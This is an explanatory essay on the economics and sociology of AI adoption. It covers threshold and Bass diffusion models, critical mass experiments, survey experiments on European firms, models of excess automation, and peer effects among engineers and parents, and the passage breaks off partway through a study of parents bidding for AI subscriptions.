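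Even with a 19 percent eager group, complete adoption also satisfies F(r) = r, because a firm with a threshold of 100 percent will adopt if everyone else has. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes how the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models in the 1970s, looked for all such equilibria, while Granovetter asked where a process that starts from zero would end. Complete adoption is unstable here. If 1 percent of firms gave up AI, the rule would take adoption from 99 percent to slightly less, and adoption would keep falling until only the eager 19 percent were left.

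The eager minority is about the same size in both versions of the second industry, and its effect depends on where the middle group's thresholds begin. Reducing the lowest thresholds from 20 to 18 percent would help the 19 percent group bring in others as much as adding two points of enthusiasts would. A cheaper product or guidance from a trade association might lower the thresholds. If they started at 30 percent, even a 29 percent eager group would bring in no one else.

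### What thresholds leave out

In these examples everyone watches everyone else and gives each person equal weight. Granovetter also worked out a case in which people count each friend twice. With equal weights, someone with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. If 20 of the crowd are friends and 15 of those friends are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and that person joins. People may also misjudge how many others have adopted. If employees hide their chatbot use from one another, adoption may already have passed many of their thresholds without anyone knowing.

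The model also assumes that nobody becomes less willing to join as more people do. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant in an unfamiliar town, where an empty room is a bad sign and a packed one means a long wait. Economists call choices strategic complements when other people's adoption makes my own more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes when it makes my own less worthwhile. For a firm that wants AI only while it gives an edge over rivals, adoption is a strategic substitute, and the firm may stop paying for AI as it spreads.

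Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter described one attempt by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to relate women's characteristics to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Dozier could only have measured some of the characteristics after the event, so this was not a real forecast.

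People may also adopt AI at the same time without influencing one another, just as people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. As Granovetter noted, if nearly everyone's threshold is 0 or 100 percent, people's choices don't depend on other people's, and the model has little to offer. An improved AI product could prompt many people to act at once in the same way. The early 2026 acceleration in ChatGPT Enterprise use affected old and new customers at once, which looks more like a shared response to something like a better product than like customers following one another.

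### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed another model in 1969, and companies still use versions of it to forecast sales. Young writes it as follows, where p is the share who have adopted:

rate of new adoption = (γ + λp) × (1 − p)

The coefficient γ is the rate at which non-adopters adopt because of outside sources, such as advertisements. λ is the rate at which they adopt because of contact with adopters, and its effect on each of them grows as p rises. Marketing textbooks usually call these the coefficients of innovation and imitation. If γ is zero, the model reduces to the plain contagion curve. If λ is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows after that, so the curve has no S-shape.

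Young plots an example with an advertising rate of γ = 0.0025 and an imitation rate of λ = 0.75. If these are yearly rates, advertising alone would persuade less than 2 percent of people in seven and a half years. With imitation added, half the population has adopted by then. Everyone in this population is alike, and the early adopters are the people an advertisement happened to reach first.

If a supplier gave the product to 5 percent of these people on the first day, everyone else would adopt about three years and nine months sooner, but the final level of adoption would be the same. The Bass model has no critical mass, because any number of adopters above zero is enough to start the process. An eager minority can therefore affect only the timing in this model, while in a threshold model it can also determine whether the majority adopts at all.

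The two models differ in the effect of one more contact. Watts and Dodds explain in *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) that in models borrowed from epidemics, every contact has the same chance of passing something on, regardless of earlier contacts. In threshold models, one more contact may have no effect or may lead a person to adopt, depending on how many came before it. Studies of innovations use both kinds of model, often without any argument for why one fits better than the other.

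### Influential people and easily influenced ones

Marketers have long believed that a few unusually influential people lead the rest. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested this belief with computer simulations of 10,000 people. Each person had a threshold and could influence a random handful of others. They called the 10 percent who influenced the most people "influentials". They made one person adopt, counted how many others followed, and repeated this many times with new populations.

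Large cascades happened only when people had a moderate number of contacts. With too few contacts, influence couldn't spread far. With too many, people were paying attention to so many others that one adopter didn't sway them. In the middle range, almost anyone could start a large cascade. When the average person influenced three others, an influential influenced about six, yet the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than the rest.

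This happens because, in the model, people who influence many others are also influenced by many. On average, people adopted once 18 percent of their contacts had. At that threshold, one adopter is enough to persuade a person with five contacts (20 percent), but a person with six contacts needs two. Cascades therefore spread through easily persuaded people, provided that enough of them were in contact with one another, and the best-connected people tended to join later.

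Watts and Dodds then tried assumptions that should favour influentials. In one version, the most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12. In sparse networks, where cascades were only just possible, influentials set off cascades more than ten times as large as the average person's. But cascades were generally smaller than when influence was more equal, because the easily persuaded people had less influence. In another version, people belonged to groups, and influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than ordinary people.

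This fits the sociologists' study of hybrid corn, in which Iowa farmers seldom named the very first adopters as people they listened to. But the simulations cover only influence between acquaintances, not influence from the media, celebrities or anyone with formal authority. A chief executive who buys AI for 10,000 employees doesn't need to persuade them one at a time. Watts and Dodds also admit that researchers know little about real networks of influence. Records of emails or shared board seats show who talks to whom, but not who pays attention to whom.

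The pattern of contacts matters even more if people need to hear from several adopters. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagions, which need one source, from complex contagions, which need at least two different ones. Hearing the same friend praise a product five times counts as one source. Centola and Macy suggest that a person might need more than one because the behaviour is more useful when others do it too, because it doesn't seem credible or respectable until several people have adopted it, or because excitement builds up in a group.

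News spreads best through casual acquaintances, because they connect circles that otherwise have little contact. Centola and Macy showed that such ties can fail to spread complex contagions, which people adopt only after seeing more than one adopter. In their model, people form a ring, each in contact with the two nearest people on either side. A single link across the ring is enough to carry a rumour to the far side. If each person needs to see two adopters, it takes three links between the same two neighbourhoods, and if each needs to see three, it takes six. If each needs to see *a* adopters, it takes *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links. Three random links are very unlikely to join the same two neighbourhoods. Random links can also break the local chain along which the behaviour was spreading, because people in the model give up a nearby contact for each distant one.

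An accountant may hear all about coding agents from one programmer friend but know nobody else who uses AI at work. If starting to use AI is a complex contagion, that friend's enthusiasm won't be enough, and adoption should spread mainly through neighbouring firms and close colleagues. Personal use of a chatbot is probably a simpler contagion, because anybody can try one privately for free. Using one for clients' work looks much more like the risky, unproven choice that Centola and Macy had in mind.

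The ring model held the number of contacts fixed and gave everyone the same threshold and influence, though larger simulations in the same study relaxed some of these assumptions. People who join an online forum, by contrast, gain contacts without losing any. If nonadopters don't discourage adoption, the extra contacts can only help it.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, looked for a critical mass in an experiment. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the software paired players at random, and each player typed a name for the face. Players earned ten cents if their names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. They saw only what they and their current partner had typed, and they didn't know the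 group's size. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had a few confederates in each group start typing the same new name and keep typing it whatever happened.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In each of the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the other players switched. Where the share was between 25 and 27 percent, 72 to 100 percent of the other players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, according to the supplement by Centola and colleagues. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

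A simple model, in which players remember roughly the last 12 names they heard and type the most common one, predicts about 80 percent of their choices. Players switch only when most of the names they remember are the new one, but a quarter of the group can still convert the rest because pairings are random and some players happen to meet several confederates in a short span. If the new name makes up a quarter of the names players hear, about one player in 70 will at any moment have heard it at least 7 times out of the last 12. Those players switch, which makes the new name slightly more common and other players more likely to switch.

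In simulations, a committed minority wins over the whole group once it reaches about 24.2 percent of the players. Centola and colleagues stress that this figure is not universal. The threshold falls to somewhat more than 10 percent when players remember only four names, because they are easier to sway, and rises to about 40 percent when they remember a hundred.

The size of the minority needed also depends on whether the new option is better. If players get twice as much from matching on the new name as on the old one, they will switch when a third of their recent partners have used it, instead of half, and a committed minority of less than 10 percent is enough. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that groups much smaller than the usual estimates of 10 to 40 percent may overturn a convention.

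A quarter of American businesses now use AI by the Census Bureau's count, but the experiment gives no reason to treat that share as a tipping point. Its players earned money only by matching one another, and neither name was more useful than the other. Most firms get some benefit from AI whether or not their rivals use it, and many lose nothing by being different. The confederates also never changed their minds, while firms can stop using AI.

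The experiment is more relevant where people have to agree on a way of working, such as whether a team writes its reports with AI or whether students may use it on shared assignments. In those cases, a quarter of the group might well change what everyone does, whether they are committed to using AI or to refusing it.

### Telling the mechanisms apart by the curve

Young distinguishes three models of how an innovation spreads. In contagion, people adopt after contact with an adopter. In social influence (the threshold model), they adopt when enough other people have, and in social learning, they adopt when evidence from earlier adopters convinces them that the innovation works. He showed that the adoption curves speed up differently in each model, even when the people in it vary widely.

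His test for contagion uses the ratio

(rate of new adoption) / (p × (1 − p))

In the Bass model this ratio equals λ + γ/p, so it falls as p rises. Young proved that it also falls however the two coefficients vary from person to person, because the people who are easiest to reach adopt first. Adoption driven by contagion also cannot keep accelerating after half the population has adopted. With thresholds or social learning, the ratio can rise and adoption can accelerate well past the halfway point. In one of Young's examples, where thresholds follow a bell curve, adoption grows faster than exponentially until it reaches 10 percent of the population.

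Suppose adoption rises from 10 to 13 percent in one year and from 50 to 65 percent in a later year. Dividing each increase by the product of the starting shares of adopters and non-adopters gives 0.03/0.09, or about 0.33, in the first year and 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, in the second. Contagion at constant rates cannot produce that rise in the ratio, so something else must have contributed. Thresholds and learning can each raise the ratio, so the rise wouldn't show which was responsible.

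According to Watts and Dodds, Young found that a threshold model explains the spread of hybrid corn better than a Bass-style model. That is some evidence for social influence, but the curves he used, from Griliches, measure acreage, so they also rise when farmers who already have the seed plant more of it. Kandler and Steele say that maps of adoption don't show whether people influenced one another, because the usual pattern of spread from place to place also fits people who differ from one another and adopt independently.

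The test also assumes that λ and γ stay constant. If AI products improve every few months, both may rise, and adoption can accelerate past the halfway mark even if contagion is the only process at work. The ratio depends on small changes in the speed of adoption, which the Census Bureau's change of question in November 2025 would hide.

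## Whether firms adopt AI because their competitors do

How much a few eager firms can increase adoption across an industry depends on the response slope, which is how strongly each firm reacts to the others' adoption. Two teams of economists have tried to measure this slope for AI by telling thousands of European firms what their rivals were doing and then asking about their plans. Some theory helps in interpreting the results, because competition can push firms towards a new technology or away from it.

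### How a rival's adoption changes the gain from adopting

A firm deciding whether to adopt AI compares the profit it would make with AI to the profit it would make without it. A rival's adoption may lower both profits, but it changes the firm's decision only if it lowers one more than the other.

Suppose an accounting firm would earn an extra $100,000 a year by using AI when none of its rivals does. Once several rivals deliver accounts overnight, clients may come to expect that speed and start leaving slower firms. The gain from adopting might then rise to $150,000, making adoption a strategic complement. If AI instead mainly helps the firm win clients from slower rivals, the gain might drop to $40,000 once those rivals are fast too, making adoption a strategic substitute. If the firm uses AI only to save time on its own paperwork, the gain stays at $100,000 whatever its rivals do.

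Jennifer Reinganum's *On the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981) models adoption decisions that are substitutes, meaning that a new technology is worth less to a firm whose rival already has it. Two identical, equally well-informed firms each commit in advance to a date for buying a machine that lowers their costs and whose price falls over time. In equilibrium, they buy at different dates.

Suppose a machine earns $120,000 a year for the only firm that has it and $60,000 a year for the second firm to get it. Its price is falling, so waiting through the first year saves $150,000, and waiting through the second, third and fourth years saves $100,000, $70,000 and $50,000. One firm buys after one year, because waiting another year would save $100,000 but forgo $120,000 in earnings. The other buys after three years, when waiting another year would save less than the $60,000 it would forgo. If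 the early firm committed to never buying the machine, its rival would have the market to itself and would buy after one year. The eager firm's purchase therefore delays its rival's by two years.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) model two firms that can watch and react to each other instead of committing to an adoption date in advance. Each firm wants to adopt before the other, which can bring the first purchase forward until the leader earns no more than the follower. The follower still waits for a lower price. Karshenas and Stoneman found little evidence of such effects in British engineering.

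### The farm treadmill

The best-known account of competition forcing people to adopt a technology comes from farming. Willard Cochrane, an American agricultural economist, described it in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). Each farmer is too small to affect the price of wheat. A few adopt a better method, produce more cheaply and sell at the old price, so they profit. Others copy them and total output rises. People don't eat much more bread when it gets cheaper, so the price of wheat falls sharply. Farmers who have adopted the method end up roughly where they began, and those who haven't must adopt it or leave farming. Their land often goes to a neighbour who adopted early.

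Suppose wheat sells for $5 a bushel and costs $4.50 to grow by the old method and $3.50 by the new one. An early adopter makes $1.50 a bushel while other farmers make 50 cents. Once enough farmers have switched that output is up 5 percent, the price falls to $4. Adopters now make 50 cents, the same as everyone made before the new method, and the holdouts lose 50 cents.

In this example the new method is worth $1 a bushel both before and after the price falls. A farmer who compared the two methods carefully would have switched at the start, so the price fall changes the decision only for farmers who had a reason to delay. Perhaps they disliked debt, doubted the new method, or were content to earn 50 cents a bushel. They could afford to wait when the price was $5, but not at $4. Without the early adopters, the price would have stayed at $5 and these farmers could have kept using the old method.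 The lower price is likely to force out farmers who wanted to switch but could not get a loan.

The treadmill therefore gives an eager minority power over firms that are slow, cautious or comfortable. It also depends on firms selling at a common price that adopters push down, which is more true of wheat than of legal advice. Where customers buy much more of something when it gets cheaper, the price falls less, and slow firms are under less pressure.

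### Telling Italian firms about their rivals

If two competitors buy AI in the same month, one may have copied the other, or both may have reacted to a new tax break. To separate these explanations, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran an experiment inside a long-running Bank of Italy survey. They asked roughly 3,000 Italian firms to estimate what share of firms of about the same size in the same sector used robotics and AI. They then told a random half of the firms the correct figures, and asked all of them what they planned to adopt by 2027.

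According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, 93 percent of firms underestimated their rivals' adoption of at least one of the technologies, and the average guess was about 25 percentage points too low. Among firms that received the correct figures, 44.3 percent planned to adopt robotics, compared with 37.6 percent of the others. The effect was about 11 points among firms whose guesses had been furthest off, with little or no effect among those that had guessed about right.

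Cullen and colleagues estimated that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt advanced technologies, its own planned robotics adoption rises by 0.735 points. That number is a response slope. Putting it into the formula for the social multiplier gives

1 / (1 − 0.735) ≈ 3.8

If something led an extra 1 percent of firms to adopt robots, and every firm then responded to every other at this rate, adoption would eventually rise by 3.8 percent of firms. An effect this strong would make an eager minority matter a great deal.

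The multiplier of 3.8 assumes that firms know what their rivals are doing, but firms in the experiment didn't. Correcting their beliefs by roughly 25 points raised robotics plans by 6.7 points, or about a quarter of a point for each point of correction, because firms gave the new figures only partial weight. That response implies a multiplier of about 1.3. The 3.8 multiplier is a better guide to a market where everyone can see who has robots, and the 1.3 multiplier to one where firms occasionally learn this from a survey.

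For AI, Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect, though they couldn't rule out a modest one. About half of the firms that received no information already planned to use AI by 2027 (48 percent for predictive AI and 52 percent for generative AI). *Competing in the Dark*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, gives the researchers' possible explanations. So many firms already planned to adopt AI that there was less room for plans to rise. Robots are also a mature technology in Italian factories, so a rival's heavy use of them is a clear sign that they are profitable, whereas a rival that has bought AI may only be experimenting. Firms had also guessed AI adoption more accurately than robot adoption, so they learned less from the correct figures.

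### The same test in twelve countries

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AI alone in the last quarter of 2025 (*Innovation without borders?*). They analysed 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries, using a telephone and online survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Senior executives, such as general managers or finance directors, answered for their firms.

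Interviewers first asked firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then told a random half of the firms the correct percentages, which came from an earlier round of the same survey. Some of these percentages rested on few answers, as the average group of similar firms had 56 respondents and the smallest had three. Every firm then estimated how many of its peers would invest in AI over the next 12 months, and what share of its own investment budget would go to AI.

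On average, firms thought 16 percent of their domestic peers had invested in AI, but about 28 percent had. Hearing the correct figures raised the share of domestic peers they expected to invest over the next year from 23.6 to 27.9 percent, and the share of their own investment they planned to spend on AI from 8.3 to 10.1 percent.

Treated firms heard both a domestic and a foreign figure, so Baumann and colleagues used differences in firms' mistakes to separate the two effects. A firm that had been far off about its own country but right about Germany, France and Italy learned only about its domestic rivals. The researchers compared firms that had made the same mistakes, only some of which had heard the correct figures. When a firm expected one more percentage point of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it planned to put 0.570 points more of its budget into AI. The figure for foreign peers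 was −0.224, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The multiplier formula, which would give about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.570, does not apply here because the estimate relates two different quantities, the share of peers that invest in AI at all and the share of one firm's budget that goes to AI. Suppose a hundred firms that already invest in AI all raise its share of their budgets from 8 to 9 percent. No additional firm has started investing, so on this estimate none of them has a reason to raise AI's share again, and the feedback that the formula adds up does not occur.

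Calculating a multiplier requires knowing how peers' investment affects whether a firm invests at all. Baumann and colleagues' estimate of this effect was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An increase would have been hard to detect because 78 percent of the firms that received no information already planned to spend something on AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that firms respond to rivals by investing more, but weak evidence that rivals lead non-users to adopt AI.

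Firms might follow their peers because they fear losing business to them, or because they take a similar firm's investment as a sign that AI is profitable. A monopolist could learn from other firms but has no rivals to fear, so if fear matters, firms should respond more strongly where they face closer competition. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern in four comparisons.

| Firms | Response to domestic peers |
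|---|---|
| Below-median turnover / above-median turnover | 0.835 / 0.430 |
| Less concentrated markets / more concentrated markets | 0.803 / 0.418 |
| Sectors that sell locally / sectors that trade across borders | 0.680 / 0.465 |
| Below-median exports / above-median exports | 0.710 / 0.490 |

In each pair, one of the two estimates is statistically weak, so the table can only suggest that fear plays a part. The Italian results on robots are partly evidence against this, because firms with large markups, which usually face little direct competition, responded most, although small firms also responded strongly.

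The foreign result limits who can influence firms, whether they respond from fear or from learning. A Portuguese builder that ignores German builders is unlikely to adopt AI because an American software start-up spends thousands of dollars a month per employee on it. The heaviest users probably influence such a firm, if at all, through products and prices, or by first persuading somebody nearby.

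Both experiments measured plans, and neither team checked whether the firms went on to buy anything. An executive who has just heard that most rivals are ahead may also name a higher figure to avoid sounding backward, since reporting a plan in a survey doesn't commit the firm to it.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Competition can also make firms automate too much even when no firm responds to any other. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry where this happens because laid-off workers are also customers.

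The industry has N identical firms, and each has L tasks, with one worker per task. A firm chooses the share α of its tasks to hand to AI. AI does a task for c instead of the wage w, which saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a constant k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover a share η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

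ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

of spending from the industry. All firms sell at the same price and divide the industry's revenue equally, so the profit of firm i is

πᵢ = Π₀ + L × (s·αᵢ − ℓ·ᾱ − (k/2)·αᵢ²)

Here Π₀ is the profit each firm would make if nobody automated, and ᾱ is the average share automated across the industry. A firm keeps all of the saving s from its own automation but bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, because its choice moves the industry average by 1/N as much. Its best choice is αᵢ = (s − ℓ/N)/k, while the choice that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do.

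One of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's numerical examples, scaled so that the wage is $100 a task, has seven firms and AI that costs $30 a task. Workers recover 30 percent of lost pay and spend half their income in the industry. Each automated task therefore saves the firm $70 and removes $35 of spending from the industry, of which the firm itself loses $5. Integrating AI adds a further cost, which rises from about zero for the first task a firm automates to $100 for the last. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35 percent.

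| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | $98.98 | $89.98 |
| This firm automates 65% | $103.48 | $94.48 |

Each of the seven firms earns $4.50 more by automating 65 percent, whatever its rivals do, so automating is what economists call a dominant strategy. As a result, each firm earns $94.48 when it could have earned $98.98. Workers lose far more, with an income of $54.50 per task instead of $75.50, including what laid-off workers recover.

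The firms in this example still earn slightly more than the $92.86 they would make without any automation. They would earn less than that if AI cost between $35 and $95 a task. At $80, each automated task would save a firm $20 and remove $35 of spending, of which that firm would bear only $5. If there were also no difficulty in automating (k = 0), every firm would automate everything and lose $15 a task.

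Firms do not automate more when their competitors do (the response slope is zero), so an eager minority has no effect on the rest and the social multiplier is one. If one of the seven firms stopped using AI, the other six would still automate 65 percent of their tasks. The pace depends mostly on the price of AI. If that fell from $30 to $10 a task, all seven firms would move to 85 percent together. Suppliers therefore seem much more likely than enthusiasts to be setting the pace.

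Firms in the model also don't undercut each other. A firm that holds back on automation gives up the savings but loses no customers, because all firms share the revenue equally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add market share in an extension where AI also lets a firm produce more. Each firm then automates further, hoping to take customers from the others, but because they all do it, their shares don't change. Better AI therefore makes the excess automation worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, which is $30 in the seven-firm example. A basic income or a tax on profits would not change any firm's choice.

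### What critics dispute

The size of the trap depends heavily on η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. If they recover all of it, the excess disappears. If they move to better-paid work, firms automate too little. A common objection to predictions of AI job losses bears on η. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which the investment firm a16z, which has money in many AI companies, accused pessimists of the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. a16z argued that people whose costs fall find new things to want, which creates new jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not assume a fixed amount of work, but they do assume that recovery is incomplete, citing research showing that laid-off workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past.

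Other critics say that the lost spending turns up elsewhere. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* replies to Citrini Research's widely read scenario of economic collapse, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite as an example of public fears. The reply points out that when AI cuts into a software company's revenue, the company's customers pay less and have money left over. In the simulated economy of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), other sources of demand make up for most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of the gain from AI reaches consumers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer part of this. In their model, spending by owners shrinks the excess but removes it only if owners spend enough of the savings within the same industry. They conclude that falling wages also shrink the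 excess, but that neither wage adjustments nor the entry of new firms can eliminate it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas open their paper with Block, the payments company, which cut nearly half of its staff of 10,000 in February 2026 and gave AI as the reason. Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, thinks such companies hired too many people during the pandemic and are using AI as an excuse to correct the mistake. If so, these layoffs are poor evidence of an automation race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that job losses have not yet reached the scale their model requires. They propose a future test of whether profits fall in industries with large layoffs, since cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits.

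Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, accept that payrolls support demand but argue that rivals' choices still matter. The firms they consider are law offices, accountants and design studios in one region, all of which already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team that works with AI, or replace part of the team with AI that it pays for by the job. The full team costs the same whether demand is high or low, but it lets the firm keep more of each dollar of revenue. Firms therefore do better to keep the full team when demand is high and to automate when it is low.

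To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm with a full team spends $300,000 a year on payroll and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. If it cuts most of the team, payroll falls to $100,000, but it keeps only 70 cents of each dollar. Each firm gets $900,000 of business from outside the region, local workers spend half their pay on these firms' services, and the owners live elsewhere.

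If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of $1.05 million and a profit of $645,000, and a firm that automated alone would make $635,000. If every firm automates, sales fall to $950,000 and profit to $565,000, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would make $555,000. No firm gains by switching alone in either case, although all of them earn more when they all keep their teams. Automation is a strategic complement here, since it becomes more worthwhile for each firm as others adopt it. The critical mass is half the firms, at which point the others gain by following. If each firm had $40,000 less outside business, the critical mass would be a tenth of the firms.

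A small eager group could therefore lead a whole region to automate in Banerjee and Wang's model, but not in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's. Banerjee and Wang also find that expectations can decide the outcome when firms reorganise at different times. From the same starting point, firms automate if they expect local demand to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. Enthusiasts who convince everyone that automation is coming might then help bring it about, even if few of them have automated much themselves.

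One model fits better if firms mostly choose between a fixed payroll and a bill that varies with sales, and the other if they save about the same on each task whatever their sales. A law office with salaried specialists looks more like the first case, and a call centre that can cut shifts at short notice looks more like the second. Both papers are theoretical and don't estimate how much spending disappears when firms automate.

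### Must firms adopt or be undercut?

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) makes the strongest version of the common business claim that firms must adopt AI or eventually disappear. It argues that company directors have a duty to run their firms efficiently, and that once competitors use AI to cut costs, those lower costs become the standard every firm has to meet. It relies on short case studies, including AI in British courts and in knowledge services, and has no data on how many firms have lost business this way.

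The treadmill applies to AI only if AI cuts adopters' costs noticeably and the savings reach customers who are willing to switch suppliers. The evidence for lower costs is thin. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a test by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster. It found that productivity growth had generally slowed. But national averages can hide large gains at a few firms, and those firms would be the ones undercutting their competitors.

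In Baumann and colleagues' survey, only 12 percent of the firms using AI named lower staff costs among their main reasons for using it, while 28 percent named better core processes. Firms that used AI little or not at all most often said that they saw no use for it or lacked the skills. A firm losing customers to cheaper, AI-equipped rivals would be unlikely to say that it saw no use for AI. Most of these firms apparently do not feel undercut yet, though some may be losing business without knowing why.

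There is better evidence that adopters grow. Baumann and colleagues cite Babina and colleagues (2024), who studied American companies in the 2010s and found that those investing more in AI had faster growth in sales, employment and market value. The growth came mainly from new products and mostly at companies that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated, which fits the idea that adopters take market share. But these companies were hiring AI specialists years before today's chatbots existed, and a small firm that buys a subscription can't expect the same results. Companies that were going to grow anyway may also have had more money to spend on AI, although Babina and colleagues tried to allow for this.

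Profits are a poor test of the claim, because on a treadmill the early adopters' extra profit doesn't last. Something similar happens in Banerjee and Wang's model, where firms compete with suppliers that sell a generic AI-made service. When AI gets cheaper, those suppliers lower their prices too. The firms' costs and the price they can charge fall in the same proportion, so their margins don't change. If that happened across an industry, a survey would show that AI had little effect on profits, even though firms without it were in serious trouble.

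A more telling test would compare adopters and non-adopters in the same market to see which lose customers or close. It would have to account for well-run firms, which tend to adopt early and would have done better anyway. Neither field experiment collected this data. The median firm that pays for AI through Ramp spends about $16 a month per employee, too little to suggest that it fears for its survival. It may have judged the threat correctly, or it may be underestimating its rivals, as most firms in both experiments did.

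## Pressure from colleagues, classmates and other parents

The surveys of European executives measured how firms respond to other firms. Most people compare themselves with their colleagues or classmates, and parents compare their children with other people's children. When their peers use AI, people may start using it too, because they learn something useful or fear falling behind. But if their peers look down on AI use, they may avoid it or hide it.

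### Engineers who tried a new tool at Microsoft

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers coding agents that run from the command line, a window where the user types instructions to the computer. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to see who started using one of them, GitHub's Copilot CLI, between 5 January and 29 April.

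The researchers had a list of every software engineer who could have tried Copilot CLI, whereas most studies of this kind cover only a tool's users. They left out people who had ever held a licence for the other agent, Claude Code, and two large divisions where Claude Code was widely available, because those engineers faced a different choice. They also left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January.

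For each remaining engineer, they recorded week by week whether that person had used the tool for the first time, and dropped the engineer from later weeks once it happened. They then fitted this model:

log odds of first use that week = week effect + division effect + the engineer's own record + colleagues' use in the previous 14 days

The week effect accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as an improvement in the tool, and the division effect accounts for lasting differences between large parts of Microsoft. The engineer's record covers seniority, years at the company, code changes submitted in the autumn, and earlier use of Copilot in a code editor.

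| Colleagues who had used the tool in the previous two weeks | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| A quarter or more of the engineers with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews | +54% | similar rise |
| Their direct manager | +82% | +22% |

Each row compares engineers who had such colleagues with engineers who had none. "Continuing" means using the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

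If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2 percent chance of starting to use the tool in a given week, odds 216 percent higher would raise that probability to about 6 percent. Over 16 weeks at those rates, 28 percent of the engineers without such colleagues would try the tool, compared with 63 percent of those with them.

That is a big difference, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar people to work together. A team that writes many small, self-contained programs might adopt a coding agent all at once without anyone copying anyone else, or a senior manager might have urged the whole group to try it. Engineers who read each other's code every week should be well placed to learn from each other, yet the link was much stronger among people who merely shared a manager's manager, which suggests that imitation is only part of the explanation.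 However, people who share a manager's manager may also share meetings and chat channels.

Colleagues' use was less strongly linked to whether engineers kept using the new tool than to whether they tried it. Engineers who already submitted the most code had 31 percent higher odds of continuing than those who submitted none. People who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. Colleagues may prompt someone to try a tool, but continued use seems to depend more on the person's own work.

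An earlier trial found almost no link between workers' use of AI and their colleagues' access to it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, a random half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Those who received it used it in 41 percent of weeks on average. By the largest estimate, having the typical share of close coworkers with a Copilot licence (11.9 percent) rather than none raised that figure by only 0.65 percentage points. Use varied far more between firms, from an average of 6.3 percent of weeks at one to 75 percent at another.

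The two findings may be compatible. The typical worker in the trial had only one close coworker with a licence, and that coworker may not have used it much. If AI use spreads as a complex contagion, in which people need to see several colleagues using it before they adopt it, a trial with so few licences would hardly show the effect. But the large differences between firms suggest that training and management can matter more than the influence of close coworkers.

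### What parents bid for AI

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of similar people clustering together by themselves varying other people's use. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers to bid for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model that their child would use for schoolwork.

Each parent stated the most the subscription was worth to them. The researchers picked one parent in a hundred and drew a random cash bonus. If the parent's bid was higher than the bonus, they received the subscription, and otherwise they received the cash. Under these rules, parents do best by bidding honestly. Suppose the subscription is worth $20 to a parent. If she bids $30 and the bonus is $25, she gets the subscription but misses out on $25. If she bids $10 and the bonus is $15, she gets $15 but misses out on the subscription.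 The study kept only people who correctly answered a question about the rules, about half of those who tried the survey.

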